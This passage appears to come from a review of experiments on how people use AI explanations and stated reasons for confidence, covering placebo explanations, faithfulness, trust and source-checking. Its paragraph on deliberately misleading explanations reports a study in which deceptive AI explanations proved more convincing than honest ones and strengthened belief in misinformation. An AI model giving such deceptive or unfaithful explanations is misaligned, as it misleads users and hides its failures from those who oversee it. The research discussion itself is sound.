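People may also judge reasons by superficial features. Warren and colleagues left out the names of the documents' sources and told participants to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to infer the sources from the format, the language and, above all, the presence of statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had actual numbers from respectable sources, although nothing showed whether the sources were respectable. People might also trust an invented reason more if it included a few figures.

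Placebo experiments test how much the content of an explanation matters. The term comes from psychology, where Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied "placebic" information, which has the form of a reason but adds nothing. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applied the idea to explanations of a model's predictions. People judged how large the model's error was in each case. Everyone saw the features of the case, scores for each feature's contribution to the prediction, and figures on the model's performance. Some also saw a written explanation, which was either the real one or one written for a different case.

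| Written explanation | Correct judgments | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly whether people saw a real explanation, a misplaced one about the wrong case, or none. People were significantly more confident with a real explanation than with none. The increase with a misplaced explanation narrowly missed significance (p = .051), and confidence didn't differ significantly between the real and misplaced explanations. So a misplaced explanation may have raised people's confidence almost as much as a real one.

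This result doesn't show that people can't tell a real explanation from a useless one. The real explanation didn't improve accuracy either, so there was little benefit to lose by replacing it. An explanation of why a model predicted a value may contain little information about how wrong that value is. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that the real explanation helped considerably or did slight harm. A better placebo test would take explanations that have been shown to help people, such as those for the logic questions, and swap them between cases.

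A deliberately misleading explanation may be more dangerous than a misplaced one, because someone has written it to fit the case. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the finding in its title, and also that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. Warren and colleagues didn't find that their explanations made people accept more wrong predictions. But they warn that an explanation could mislead by selecting evidence or quoting it out of context, and that people might be less likely to notice this in longer or more complicated documents.

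Neither the placebo experiment nor the one on deceptive systems tested reasons for a model's confidence. The placebo task comes fairly close, since judging the size of an error is much like judging how far to trust a prediction, but its explanations were about the prediction. An experimenter could test reasons for confidence by varying only the reason and keeping the answer, confidence level and documents the same. One group would see a reason that had passed a causal test, a second would see an equally accurate statement about the documents that had failed it, and a third would see no reason. If the first two groups made equally good decisions, any benefit over the third group would come from describing the documents accurately, and the reason's faithfulness wouldn't have mattered for this task.

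Experience might not teach people to tell a model's real reasons from false ones. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of a model's answers more than its stated confidence did. Someone who uses a system for months may therefore learn how often it is right. But finding out that an answer was wrong doesn't reveal why the model was unsure about it, so people could keep believing a false reason even after a great deal of feedback.

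### When a reason helps and when it misleads

The argument for giving reasons is that they help people decide what to check. In an example from the medical paper, a model wrongly predicts lung cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916. The explanation attributes more than half of this, 0.48, to the patient being a smoker. An oncologist who saw the explanation said that "smoker" was not enough and that they needed to know how much the patient smoked. The score alone would have given the oncologist no specific question to ask.

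But the oncologist slightly misread the 0.48. The scores are the method's reconstruction errors, with more weight on features that matter for the prediction, so a high value for smoking means the network reconstructed this important feature poorly. Asking how much someone smokes is sensible medical practice, but the score doesn't show that the answer would have made the model surer or corrected its prediction.

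How accurate a reason has to be depends on what people would check without it. Suppose an answer has one real weakness among three possible ones, and a reader has time to check only one. A reader who chooses at random would find it a third of the time. Following reasons that are right 60% of the time would nearly double that rate, and following reasons that are right 20% of the time would lower it. An expert who would find the weakness half the time without help would benefit only from reasons that are right more than half the time.

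A reason can pass this test without being faithful. If two trial reports disagree, they are worth reading closely, even if the model's confidence was low only because they were long. Faithfulness matters more when the reader wants to dismiss the doubt. Suppose they read both reports, find that one trial was badly designed, and conclude that the model's uncertainty no longer applies. That conclusion makes sense if the disagreement caused the low confidence. But if the confidence was low because the model had never encountered the drug being tested, the reader has accepted the answer without resolving that problem.

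People also have to be able to act on the reason. Poelitz and colleagues describe earlier work in which people struggled with the same cases on which the AI had low confidence, so their decisions didn't improve. Someone who can't identify rare blood cells won't answer better when told, correctly, that the model is unsure because a photo shows a rare cell, although the reason might persuade them to ask a colleague.

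The argument against giving reasons is that they make a system seem more credible than it is. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model's output and hide how it fails. Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy on the visual puzzles, and in four responses, the medical experts were more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation agreed with them. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of people given no reason opened every document, compared with 55% of those given a reason for the AI's certainty.

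That last figure may mean that people needed to open fewer documents because the explanations quoted from them, and their decisions were no worse. But the documents were also short and one click away, so they were easy to check when something seemed odd. In a real system they might be long, or behind links few people follow. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the sources. If a reason replaces most of the checking people would otherwise do, its accuracy matters much more than in this experiment.

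Trust might affect this too. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29), but these correlations are small and don't show which came first. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more also tended to use its predictions more often (0.43), yet the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups had almost the same average trust and used the predictions about equally often, so these figures can't all be right if they describe the same measures.
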